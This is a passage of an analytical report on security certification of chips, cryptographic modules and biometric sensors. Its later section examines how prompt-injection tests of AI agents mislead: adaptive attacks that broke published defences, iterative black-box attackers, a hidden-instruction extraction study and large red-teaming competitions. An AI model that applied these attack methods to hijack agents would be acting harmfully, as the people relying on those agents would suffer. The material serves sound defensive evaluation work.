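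The points scale is a rough test of the second reading. The scores below are inferred from the researchers' descriptions, for an attacker who can read the published work. They are based on the general table, whereas laboratories rate smart cards and similar chips by special rules.

| Factor | ROCA (2048-bit key) | Minerva | TPM-FAIL | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one month: 4 | One day: 0 | One day: 0 | Up to one month: 4 |
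| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary: 0 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| AVA_VAN levels still met | 1 and 2 | None | None | 1 to 3 |

Several entries are debatable. For example, the rented computers for ROCA might count as specialised equipment, which would add 4 points. But Infineon's level 5 chips had to withstand every attack below 25 points, and no reasonable adjustment would raise any of these attacks to 25 once they were public.

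The second reading therefore depends on how hard the attacks were before publication. For EUCLEAK, a fair evaluator could have either passed or failed the chip. An expert with specialised equipment and easy access scores 11 points before any time is counted. If finding and developing the attack takes up to four months, the total is 24 and a level 5 chip fails. If it takes up to five months, the total is 26 and the chip passes. Roche's project lasted two years with long breaks, and he does not say how many months he worked. An attacker who had obtained the source code would have needed less time but scored more points for knowledge.

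ROCA is also a reasonable case for the second reading, because the evaluators would have had to discover new mathematics. The researchers did not state in their summaries how long the discovery took, so nobody can score it the same way.

The attack on the Minerva card was not difficult enough to excuse the flaw. CRoCS had it working within four weeks of noticing the leak, using equipment that anyone can buy, which gives it a difficulty rating of about 11 points. The certificate was still correct, because it made no claim about ECDSA. That is little help to a customer who bought a certified card to sign documents and would have had to read two sets of certification documents to discover the problem.

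The second reading does not fit TPM-FAIL. The manufacturer claimed that the chip resisted timing attacks, the technique was known, and measuring how long a signature takes is among the simplest tests a laboratory can run. Janovsky and colleagues point out that manufacturers pay the laboratories that test their products, which gives the laboratories a reason to let weak products pass. They do not show that this happened here, and an ordinary oversight would explain the result just as well.

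These four cases cannot show how often evaluations fail, because researchers publish the attacks that succeed, and nobody counts the flaws that laboratories found and manufacturers fixed before certification. Moghimi and colleagues may be right that the process needs to change, but their evidence is one clear failure and one arguable one.

Even if a laboratory could not have foreseen an attack, the old certificate became misleading once the attack was public. The older schemes left the response largely to manufacturers, who mostly repaired their products but did not reliably provide a public notice on the certificate of the version people already owned.

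The EUCC would have required more in a case like EUCLEAK. At 15 points, the flaw could not have counted as residual for a level 5 chip, so Infineon would have had to report it and propose a remedy. A working repair came 98 days after the first warning, longer than the normal 42-day suspension but within the one-year maximum. The certification body would then have had to decide whether a repair that mostly reaches new chips counts as a remedy.

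## Expiry and retesting in cryptographic, payment and biometric certification

A new attack on a Common Criteria product has no effect on its certificate until somebody opens a review, which is usually left to the manufacturer. Other programmes rely more on dates and published lists. The American and Canadian governments list approved cryptographic products and change a product's status when it becomes too old or turns out to be faulty. Payment chip makers must have their products reviewed against current attacks before their certificates are extended. Laboratories that test fingerprint and face sensors expect some attacks to succeed and measure how often they do.

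### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

FIPS 140 is the American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data inside a larger product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security announced their joint validation programme in 1995. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), US federal agencies that need cryptography must use a validated module, and data encrypted by any other module count as unprotected.

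Accredited laboratories check each module against a list of statements that must be true at its claimed security level, from 1 to 4. For each statement, the vendor supplies prescribed evidence and the tester carries out prescribed steps. A separate programme tests the algorithms by comparing their results with known answers. NIST calls this conformance testing. The certificate does not state how strong an attacker the module withstood, so when a better attack appears, nobody can recalculate a score as they could for the encrypted drive. The two agencies instead have to decide whether the flaw makes the module insecure or breaks a requirement.

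The Go Cryptographic Module, a software library for Go programs, has a level 1 certificate that runs until 12 November 2031. NIST marks physical security and non-invasive security as not applicable to it. Non-invasive security means protection against attacks such as measuring a device's power consumption. Extracting a key from a laptop in this way would therefore not contradict the certificate.

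The certificate also does not cover the application around the module, as Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University explains in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026). A manufacturer may advertise a product as "FIPS 140-3 Inside" if it contains an unaltered validated module, but NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. An encrypted drive with a validated module could still store its owner's PIN where a thief can read it.

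### Active, historical and revoked modules

Every certificate has one of three statuses. The table combines the manual with NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* and NIST's *Validated Modules*.

| Status | Typical reasons | What federal agencies may do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | NIST and its Canadian partner validated the module within the last five years (two for an interim validation) | Use it in new and existing systems |
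| Historical | The certificate has reached its end date, an algorithm has lost its approval, or the module depends on another that has become historical | Keep it in existing systems after assessing the risk, but not put it in new ones |
| Revoked | The module has a security flaw, usually one that needs a change to the code, or the vendor supplied false information | Nothing: they must stop using it |

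NIST applied the five-year limit from 1 February 2017. It moved all certificates last validated before February 2012 to the historical list, along with all certificates under FIPS 140-1, the oldest version of the standard. Like the five-year limit on Common Criteria certificates, this rule depends on a certificate's age and not on any attack.

The dates for outdated algorithms are more closely related to attackers' progress. NIST publishes the date on which modules become historical if they still offer an outdated method as approved. For RSA keys and signatures made under the old standard FIPS 186-2, that date was 1 September 2020. Such a date affects every such module at once, without a report from anyone or a new test. This is a useful addition to Common Criteria, whose evaluators do not analyse attacks on the algorithms themselves. It would not have caught ROCA, however, because the algorithm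 in that case was sound.

Some modules use functions from another validated module. When that module's certificate expires, the dependent module becomes historical the same day, even if its own end date is later. For Common Criteria certificates, Janovsky and colleagues needed a program to work out which cards depended on which chips.

A buyer cannot tell from historical status alone why a module is on the historical list. NIST explains that the status does not mean revocation, and that a module may be there simply because it is more than five years old. But under the manual, the agencies can also make a module historical because its vendor has not corrected a problem in time.

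NIST's advice on buying historical modules is not quite consistent. On its general page, NIST allows agencies to buy them for older systems, but its warning on historical certificates advises against including the modules in "new procurements". An agency that needs a spare part for an old system could be unsure which advice to follow. The general page is probably the better guide because it is more specific.

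### When somebody finds a flaw

Anyone can report that a validated module does not meet the standard. According to NIST, the programme checks whether the report is specific and technically sound, removes sensitive details and sends it to the laboratory that tested the module. If the laboratory thinks the report may be right, the two confirm the fault together. The programme then looks into the testing methods used, working with the laboratory's accreditation body.

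The CCRA rules offer an outside researcher nothing comparable. The original laboratory still gives the first opinion on a fault it may have missed, but it knows its work will be examined if the fault is real.

The two agencies can revoke the certificate, add a warning to the public entry or leave it as it is. Vendors and laboratories that discover a problem themselves must report it and propose a date for the fix. NIST considers how serious the problem is, how soon the vendor promises to fix it and whether the vendor came forward on its own. It may leave the module active in the meantime. There is no fixed deadline, but a vendor that takes too long risks having its certificate marked historical or revoked.

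For flaws with an entry in the public CVE list there is a shorter route. Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018) describes the route under FIPS 140-2, from the point of view of a company that sells encryption products:

1. The vendor repairs the published vulnerability and changes nothing else.
2. It gives the new version to a laboratory, which tests the requirements that the repair affects.
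3. If the repair changes an algorithm, the algorithm has to pass its own tests again.
4. The vendor pays no certification fee and does not have to meet guidance issued since the original validation, but the certificate's end date stays the same.

These terms are well chosen because a vendor can repair a flaw without having to bring the rest of the module up to date, which might otherwise be a reason to delay. The vendor also cannot use a small repair to gain another five years. FIPS 140-3 still has a separate procedure for these repairs. When a vendor completes it, NIST may remove the vulnerable version from the certificate, which effectively revokes that version.

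Until then, users face the same problem as the encrypted drive's buyers. The old version keeps its validation, but the repaired version has none because nobody has tested the new code. NIST nevertheless "strongly" recommends installing the repair and leaves the details to each organisation's risk management. The advice is sensible for security, but an agency that follows it is running a module that, by NIST's own rule, gives its data no recognised protection.

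Larger changes can take a long time to certify. Hurst (2026) reports in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that version 3.5 of the encryption library OpenSSL appeared in April 2025 and its validated module received a certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. This was a new version with new algorithms, so a single repair should take less time. But users may have to wait again after the certificate arrives. If a manufacturer has built OpenSSL into its own program, updating the computer's copy does not update that program, and the customer needs a new release from the manufacturer.

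The new algorithms in OpenSSL 3.5 include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are meant to withstand quantum computers that could break the methods now in common use. By December 2026, Hurst had found them in only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records he had collected. The attack is known years in advance, but agencies that must use validated modules still have few that include these algorithms.

### The end of FIPS 140-2

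NIST began validating modules against the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020. It set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could put FIPS 140-2 modules into new systems. NIST planned to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to the historical list after that day.

In April 2026, NIST reported over 1,000 active modules across both versions, out of more than 5,000 validated since the programme began, so most were already inactive before September. An unofficial, undated copy of NIST's database by the programmer ethanolivertroy lists about 1,070 active modules and about 4,100 that have expired or lost their validation. Probably fewer than 1,070 certificates were due to move, because the active modules included FIPS 140-3 ones and NIST had long since stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2.

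The change could matter a good deal to organisations whose rules refer to the list, even though it made none of the affected modules easier to attack. One such organisation is the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies voting systems. The federal standard for these systems requires their cryptographic modules to be active when the commission certifies them (EAC, 2026). A manufacturer with a finished voting machine might therefore have had to replace the machine's module solely because of the date. In *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026), the commission called the transition a challenge and issued a formal decision meant to keep testing and certification going.

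The commission is only partly right that active modules receive regular review, which is how it defends its requirement. A module can stay active for five years without a new test if nobody reports a problem. NIST was less strict about the transition and advised agencies to keep using FIPS 140-2 modules until replacements became available.

### Payment chips and terminals

EMVCo maintains the technical specifications for chip payments and evaluates the security of the chips in bank cards and of the platforms built on them. The provider has a laboratory analyse the product's weaknesses and attack it, and EMVCo reviews the laboratory's report. EMVCo works with the laboratory to resolve any problems with the report and issues a certificate once it is complete and satisfactory, according to EMVCo's *Chip & Platform Approval Process*. EMVCo had evaluated more than 900 card products and 190 mobile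 products by May 2025 (EMVCo, 2025).

Many makers of payment chips choose a Common Criteria evaluation because they also sell the same chip for passports and identity cards. Keysight's *EMVCo certification*, a page advertising its testing services, says that EMVCo recognises the results. One chip can therefore hold two certificates based on the same laboratory work, and an attack the laboratory missed would undermine both.

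EMVCo's certificates expire, and the provider must submit the product for a new review to extend them. EMVCo requires these reviews to consider the latest threats. A Common Criteria re-assessment does much the same. A chip maker that wants to keep supplying banks has a strong commercial reason to return to the laboratory, so the review takes place even if no one has published an attack. This makes it good at catching gradual changes such as cheaper equipment or better software.

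According to EMVCo (2025), each global or national payment network, rather than EMVCo, sets its own approval requirements and validity periods for shop terminals and decides how to enforce them. A shop with an old terminal has to ask its bank or the network whether it may keep using the terminal, and the answer may differ between networks.

Terminals that accept PINs usually need a further approval under the PCI PTS programme, which covers protecting the PIN against tampering. These approvals also expire on set dates. Terminals already in shops still work after their approval expires, and the card companies decide how long shops may keep them.

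Bank cards themselves are easier to deal with because they expire, so a chip that a bank has stopped ordering will go out of use within a few years. The bank may tolerate a moderate weakness for that long, especially if it can watch for suspicious payments. Passports can be valid for ten years, and a government has no comparable way to detect that someone has copied a passport's key.

### A defence that sometimes fails

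A fingerprint sensor has to accept its owner's finger, even though no two scans of it are identical, and reject copies made of gelatine or silicone. Designers can make the sensor stricter, but it will then reject its owner more often. No setting eliminates both kinds of error, so a requirement that every fake must fail would be very hard to meet.

Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing biometric sensors against fakes, a laboratory makes several kinds of fake, presents each kind many times and reports how often the sensor accepts it. The laboratory also reports how often the sensor rejects genuine users, because a sensor could block every fake by rejecting everybody. The standard specifies how to measure these error rates, but certification programmes set the pass marks. One such programme is run by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logging in without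 passwords.

Laboratories should count each kind of fake separately. Suppose a laboratory presents ten kinds of fake finger 100 times each, and the sensor accepts 60 of the silicone ones and none of the others. The average acceptance rate is 6%, but a thief who has read about the sensor will use silicone and get in about 60% of the time. A limit of, say, 10% would exclude this sensor only if it applied to each kind of fake rather than to the average.

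The rate for a single attempt is also not the thief's chance of success. If a sensor accepts 5% of attempts with a certain fake and allows five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23,

or almost one in four. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. Perhaps the sensor accepts nearly every copy of some people's fingers and none of other people's. The average could still be 5%, but the unlucky owners would have hardly any protection, and a second attempt would seldom help a thief who had failed once. To distinguish these cases, a buyer would need the results for each person as well as the average.

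A biometric sensor that an attack can fool once in twenty attempts would score poorly on the points scale that evaluators use for Common Criteria products, because a thief who can keep trying needs only a little more time to succeed. A 5% error rate is acceptable when the device limits the number of attempts and then requires something else, such as a PIN. A phone buyer therefore learns little from a certificate for the sensor alone without also knowing how many attempts the phone allows.

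New kinds of fake are a more serious problem. The measured rates apply only to the kinds the laboratory made. If someone discovers that the sensor accepts a copy printed with conductive ink, the measured rate for silicone remains correct, but a thief can use the printed copy instead. Nobody can estimate the new fake's success rate from the old rates, because it may work for a different reason.

A programme can add the new fake to its tests, which helps people who buy sensors certified later. Owners of older devices benefit only if somebody retests those devices and the manufacturer can improve them with new software. ISO/IEC 30107-3 leaves these decisions to the programmes that use it. A programme could, for instance, require laboratories to test each certified sensor against every important new fake within a few months. That would be much cheaper than repeating the whole evaluation, since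 the laboratory would need to make only one kind of fake and would already know how the sensor works.

### How the programmes compare

| | FIPS 140 modules | Payment chips under EMVCo |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a retest | The vendor submits a corrected or renewed module; a report from anyone can start an investigation | The provider, when it wants a longer certificate |
| How often | After five years if the module is to stay active, and after relevant changes | Regularly, before each extension |
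| Whether failure is public | Revoked and historical modules have public entries | The lists contain successful products, and only if the provider wants them published |
| What users must do | Federal agencies must stop using revoked modules and assess the risk of historical ones | Follow the rules of their payment network |

Biometric sensors do not have a column because the answers depend on the programme, and the test standard does not supply them.

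The FIPS 140 program discloses failures most openly, but the basic search on NIST's website covers only active modules, and finding revoked ones requires the advanced search. EMVCo's lists are less informative, since a chip may be missing because it failed its renewal or because its maker never asked for publication.

FIPS 140 also has the firmest rule for users, since a federal agency has to stop using a revoked module. After a European certification body withdraws a certificate, the owner may go on using the product unless some other rule forbids it. The FIPS rule protects the agency's data, but if thousands of government computers depend on one library, revoking its certificate means replacing it on all of them, perhaps before a validated replacement exists. The two agencies then have good reason to issue a warning or give the vendor more time, even for a flaw that would justify revocation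 in a less widely used module.

The payment industry's renewals avoid some of this pressure because everyone knows the date in advance and banks can order different chips before it arrives. But the renewals are too slow for an attack that appears the month after a review. A programme would need regular reviews to handle attacks that gradually become easier, and a way to act at once when a new attack is published. FIPS 140 has a way to act at once, but its five-year renewal is a weak substitute for regular reviews of attacks, since the laboratory checks whether the module meets the current requirements and does not have to measure how much easier it has become to attack.

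## Why passing known prompt injections says little about later ones

A laboratory could test an AI agent as it tests a fingerprint sensor, by attacking it many times and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If the laboratory plants 300 prompt injections in letters and web pages and the agent obeys none of them, the result is good evidence that the agent resists similar attacks but weak evidence that it would resist one invented next year. A larger test of the same kind would not help much in predicting how the agent would handle new attacks.

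### What 300 failed attacks prove

Zero successes do not mean that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The laboratory would need 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%.

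As with the fingerprint sensor, an attacker can usually try again. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each email has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. So an agent that passed all 300 tests might still fail against a patient attacker more often than not. To show with the same confidence that an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed less than 5% of the time, the laboratory would need about 5,800 tests without a failure.

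Real attempts are seldom independent. Three hundred rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason, and the laboratory learns little more than it would have from ten. The second formula can also exaggerate the danger, because an average may hide differences between tasks. If an agent resists every attack on half its tasks and gives in to 10% of attempts on the other half, its average rate is 5%, and the formula predicts that at least one of 100 attempts on a task would succeed in over 99% of cases, when the true figure is about 50%.

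### Nobody can sample future attacks

The laboratory cannot sample future prompt injections at random, as a pollster samples names from an electoral roll, because no list of them exists. It uses the attacks its staff know or can think of, as chip evaluators do when they search for known weaknesses. Both formulas therefore apply only to the kind of attack used in the test.

Attackers reuse wordings that work and drop those that fail, rather than choosing at random. If one wording in 10,000 reliably gets past an agent, a test of randomly chosen wordings will probably miss it and measure an attack success rate near zero, but anyone who has found it will succeed almost every time.

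Researchers distinguish between static attacks, which are prepared without reference to the defence being tested, and adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to it. A model can become much better at resisting static attacks while improving very little against adaptive ones.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested this on a model that had already done well. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI published in January 2025, describes attacks on agents running on the October 2024 upgrade of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each scenario, the agent works on an ordinary task for its user and encounters text that tries to make it do something harmful.

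The upgraded model resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for it using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the strongest old one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, even though they were designed only for office tasks.

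CAISI tested a single model, which is now old, so the 81% figure doesn't show how current agents would perform. But only the attacks changed between the two tests, so they explain the difference in results. An institution that had certified the agent based on the first figure would have been wrong within weeks.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

The largest study of this gap, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 published defences from many research groups, using attacks adapted to each defence. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

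The attacks fell into four classes. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal values to calculate which changes to a text would bring the attacker closer to the goal. In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes candidate attacks and receives a reward when one works. Search attacks keep the best candidates from each round and have a language model vary them. In the fourth class, people wrote the attacks, and more than 500 took part in an online competition. The automated attacks all repeat the same cycle of proposing candidates, scoring them and selecting the best.

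The table gives the highest success rate that Nasr and colleagues report for an automated attack on each defence. Two of the 12 defences protect against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of the model.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
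| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel | Every case, with over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
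| | MELON | 95%, or 76% without knowledge of the defence |

Static attacks had rarely succeeded against the same defences. AgentDojo's own attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. But human attackers produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone. In a selection of scenarios that both people and the automated search method attempted, the search method succeeded in 69%, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

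The filters failed because planted text can look like a company rule or a routine step in the user's own task. A filter strict enough to stop such text would also stop a lot of harmless mail. Stacking several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they block careless attackers with little effort.

The study has an important limitation for rating attacks by effort. The researchers gave themselves large amounts of computing power and, in some cases, feedback that an outsider would not get, such as a filter's confidence score. They state that they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. An optimised attack also follows many failed ones, so a 95% success rate is not the chance that an outsider's first attempt would succeed. Because they tested each defence with its own original procedure, the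 rates do not show which defence is best.

The study shows that a defence can hold old attacks to a near-zero success rate and still give almost no protection against new ones. Surviving adaptive attacks doesn't prove that a defence is secure either. The researchers argue that passing a test shows only that the test failed to break the defence.

### How much effort the attacker needs

Three studies from 2026 used cheaper attackers, which makes them more relevant to ordinary criminals.

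*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that attacks an agent without access to its internals. The tool first tries known attacks on the defended agent. A language model then studies which ones worked, guesses what kind of defence is in place and writes a new attack. After six rounds, the tool keeps the best attack it has written. The attacker only needs to see when an attack has succeeded. For example, a thief who redirects payments can check whether the money has arrived.

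They tested ten defences on five models. PIGuard had stopped every static attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the tool's attacks got through. For another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. PIGuard's rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 0% to 4.6%, so a result for one combination of filter and model doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

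The choice of model can also make a defence look good. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Any filter tested on that model would appear nearly perfect, even if it did nothing.

The share of attacks that PIGuard lets through depends heavily on the attacker. It let through none of the static attacks, 28% after six rounds of attack by a language model, and 71% when Nasr and colleagues attacked it with a larger budget. The studies used different set-ups, so the three figures are not strictly comparable, but a certificate that gave any one of them without describing the attacker would be nearly meaningless. AutoDojo's figures are not upper limits on attack success either. Its attacks did worse than the old ones against some weak defences, partly because Ma and colleagues required every new attack to differ from those AutoDojo started with.

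He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap. They compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of seven defences. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a difference of 20.1 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 11.5 points.

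Part of this difference may come from the choice of test cases rather than from adaptation. The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases. To save computation, they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they chose because those cases were vulnerable. Including the static rate on the same 40 cases would have made the comparison fairer.

Their explanation for the gap is that the defences they tested check whether a text looks or behaves like an attack, and an attacker who controls the text can change how it looks. He and colleagues trained a model to check instead whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. In their own tests, this defence kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models.

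That result is promising, but it comes from the people who designed the defence. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020 researchers broke 13 defences against manipulated images, even though the inventors had already tested them with attacks adapted to each defence. Inventors tend to think of the attacks they have prepared for, so someone else should test the defence.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) attacked a detector he had written. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of the 20 he wrote using knowledge of how it compared words. A combination of several detectors caught all 20 attacks written to evade another of his detectors, but he had not adapted those attacks to the combination. These results are only illustrations, because each test used just 20 attacks. He also cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues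 in which adaptive attacks got past each of the eight defences tested more than half the time.

### When a long test suddenly fails

The third study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), is about duration. The researchers put three secrets in a chatbot's hidden instructions and had an automated attacker try to persuade it to reveal them. They compared nine configurations, from no defence to all defences combined, in rounds of ten attacks each.

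In the first 25 rounds only the undefended chatbot gave everything away, although most of the others had begun to leak fragments. The researchers then kept going. The five single defences that had already leaked all broke:

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| A ranking of instructions by priority | 247 |
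| Security rules repeated at both ends | 277 |

Against each defence, the attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then obtained nearly everything in a single round. The last defence in the table had survived 276 rounds, or about 2,760 attacks, without a serious leak. The 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the rate of serious leaks at about 0.11% per attempt. That bound was correct for those attempts, but it did not indicate that the defence would fail in round 277, after which the attacker had a method to reuse.

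These attacks came from the chatbot's own user rather than from injections in a document, so the numbers may not carry over to agents that read other people's mail. The researchers also switched off the model's built-in safety filters for the main comparison. Most of the researchers list Swept AI as their affiliation. The company sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

One kind of defence survived all 500 rounds. It was a simple program outside the model that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000. Their scoring, like the filter, looked for exact pieces of text, so a reply that spelled out a secret in code could have passed the filter and counted as no leak. The researchers acknowledge this weakness in both.

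### A quarter of a million attempts

Public competitions can simulate real attackers more closely than a small team can. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI developers and the British and American government institutes. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign of it.

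At least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept finding successful attacks at a roughly steady rate until the end, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Almost none of the attacks that had worked on other models succeeded against Opus 4.5, and none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL did. A laboratory that collects its test attacks from weak models could therefore see hundreds of them fail against a strong model and learn very little about how secure that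 model is.

An attack can also be reliable even when the average success rate is low. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. At a 50% success rate, an attacker who sends such a text three times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is the success rate across all the attempts competitors made while looking for such an attack.

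Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. But the rates also include beginners' failed attempts, and a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes. A real attacker with their skill might do better than the average despite knowing less.

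*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, reports much higher attack success rates, nearly 100% across models and situations. The two competitions' figures probably measure different things, since failed attempts lower a per-attempt success rate but not a count of the scenarios that someone eventually broke. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI staff treat the newer event mainly as a way to compare models and collect attacks for better tests, which seems the right use for it.

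### The rates developers publish

Some developers now include prompt-injection rates in their system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, the model resisted prompt injection better than any rival in the comparison. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 (the previous version), 16.5% for Muse Spark (the best model from another company) and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

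These are real improvements on a shared test, but the test seems closer to a static one. TechFeed describes it as a collection of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. It replaced an older collection on which Claude models did so well that it was no longer useful for comparing them. Gray Swan also gives developers the competition attacks on their own models to help them make those models more robust. If Anthropic trained Opus 5 on similar material, which is possible but not established, the 2.0% would overstate the model's robustness even more.

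Developers' figures can also be used to check the formula for repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts, using attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong. VentureBeat gives success rates for attacks on Opus 4.6 operating a graphical desktop without extra safeguards. The last row comes from CAISI's January 2025 test, in which staff repeated attacks involving five harmful tasks.

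| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |

The reported rates are always lower than the formula predicts, and the difference grows with the number of attempts. We would expect this if attacks succeed quickly on some tasks and almost never on others. CAISI saw this directly. Its attacks could often make the agent run a malicious program, but could much less often make it steal and delete files, which would be disastrous. Separate figures for each harmful action would be more useful to a buyer than an average.

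The same model's attack success rate can vary widely with the attack and the setting. Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5% in the public competition and 4.7% against the very strong attacks. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, but on the desktop the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1% even with safeguards on. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports 7.03% for single attempts in programming, 2.09% with safeguards on, and about 31% in a web browser before safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat mostly failed, while those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

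The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If each scenario were one independent attempt, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Several determined attempts per scenario would make the evidence stronger, but only about the attackers who made them. The result is also limited to Anthropic's own software, and a company that builds its own agent on the model may not have the same safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

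### Restricting what the agent can do

The defences that failed most badly try to stop the model from obeying planted text. Others limit the damage when it does obey. The best-known of these is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. They explain that systems of this type plan the task before the agent reads any outside material, so that the material cannot redirect it. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of information came from and prevents untrusted content from reaching an action with serious consequences.

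A choir secretary might ask for one line about each of forty applicants. A system of this kind would fix the steps from her request alone: open the letters, summarise them and show her the result. If a letter asks the agent to email the other applicants' addresses to a stranger, the model may be completely fooled, but the program that carries out the steps has no email step to perform. If she had asked to send the summary to the choir's chairman, the program could require that his address come from her and not from a letter.

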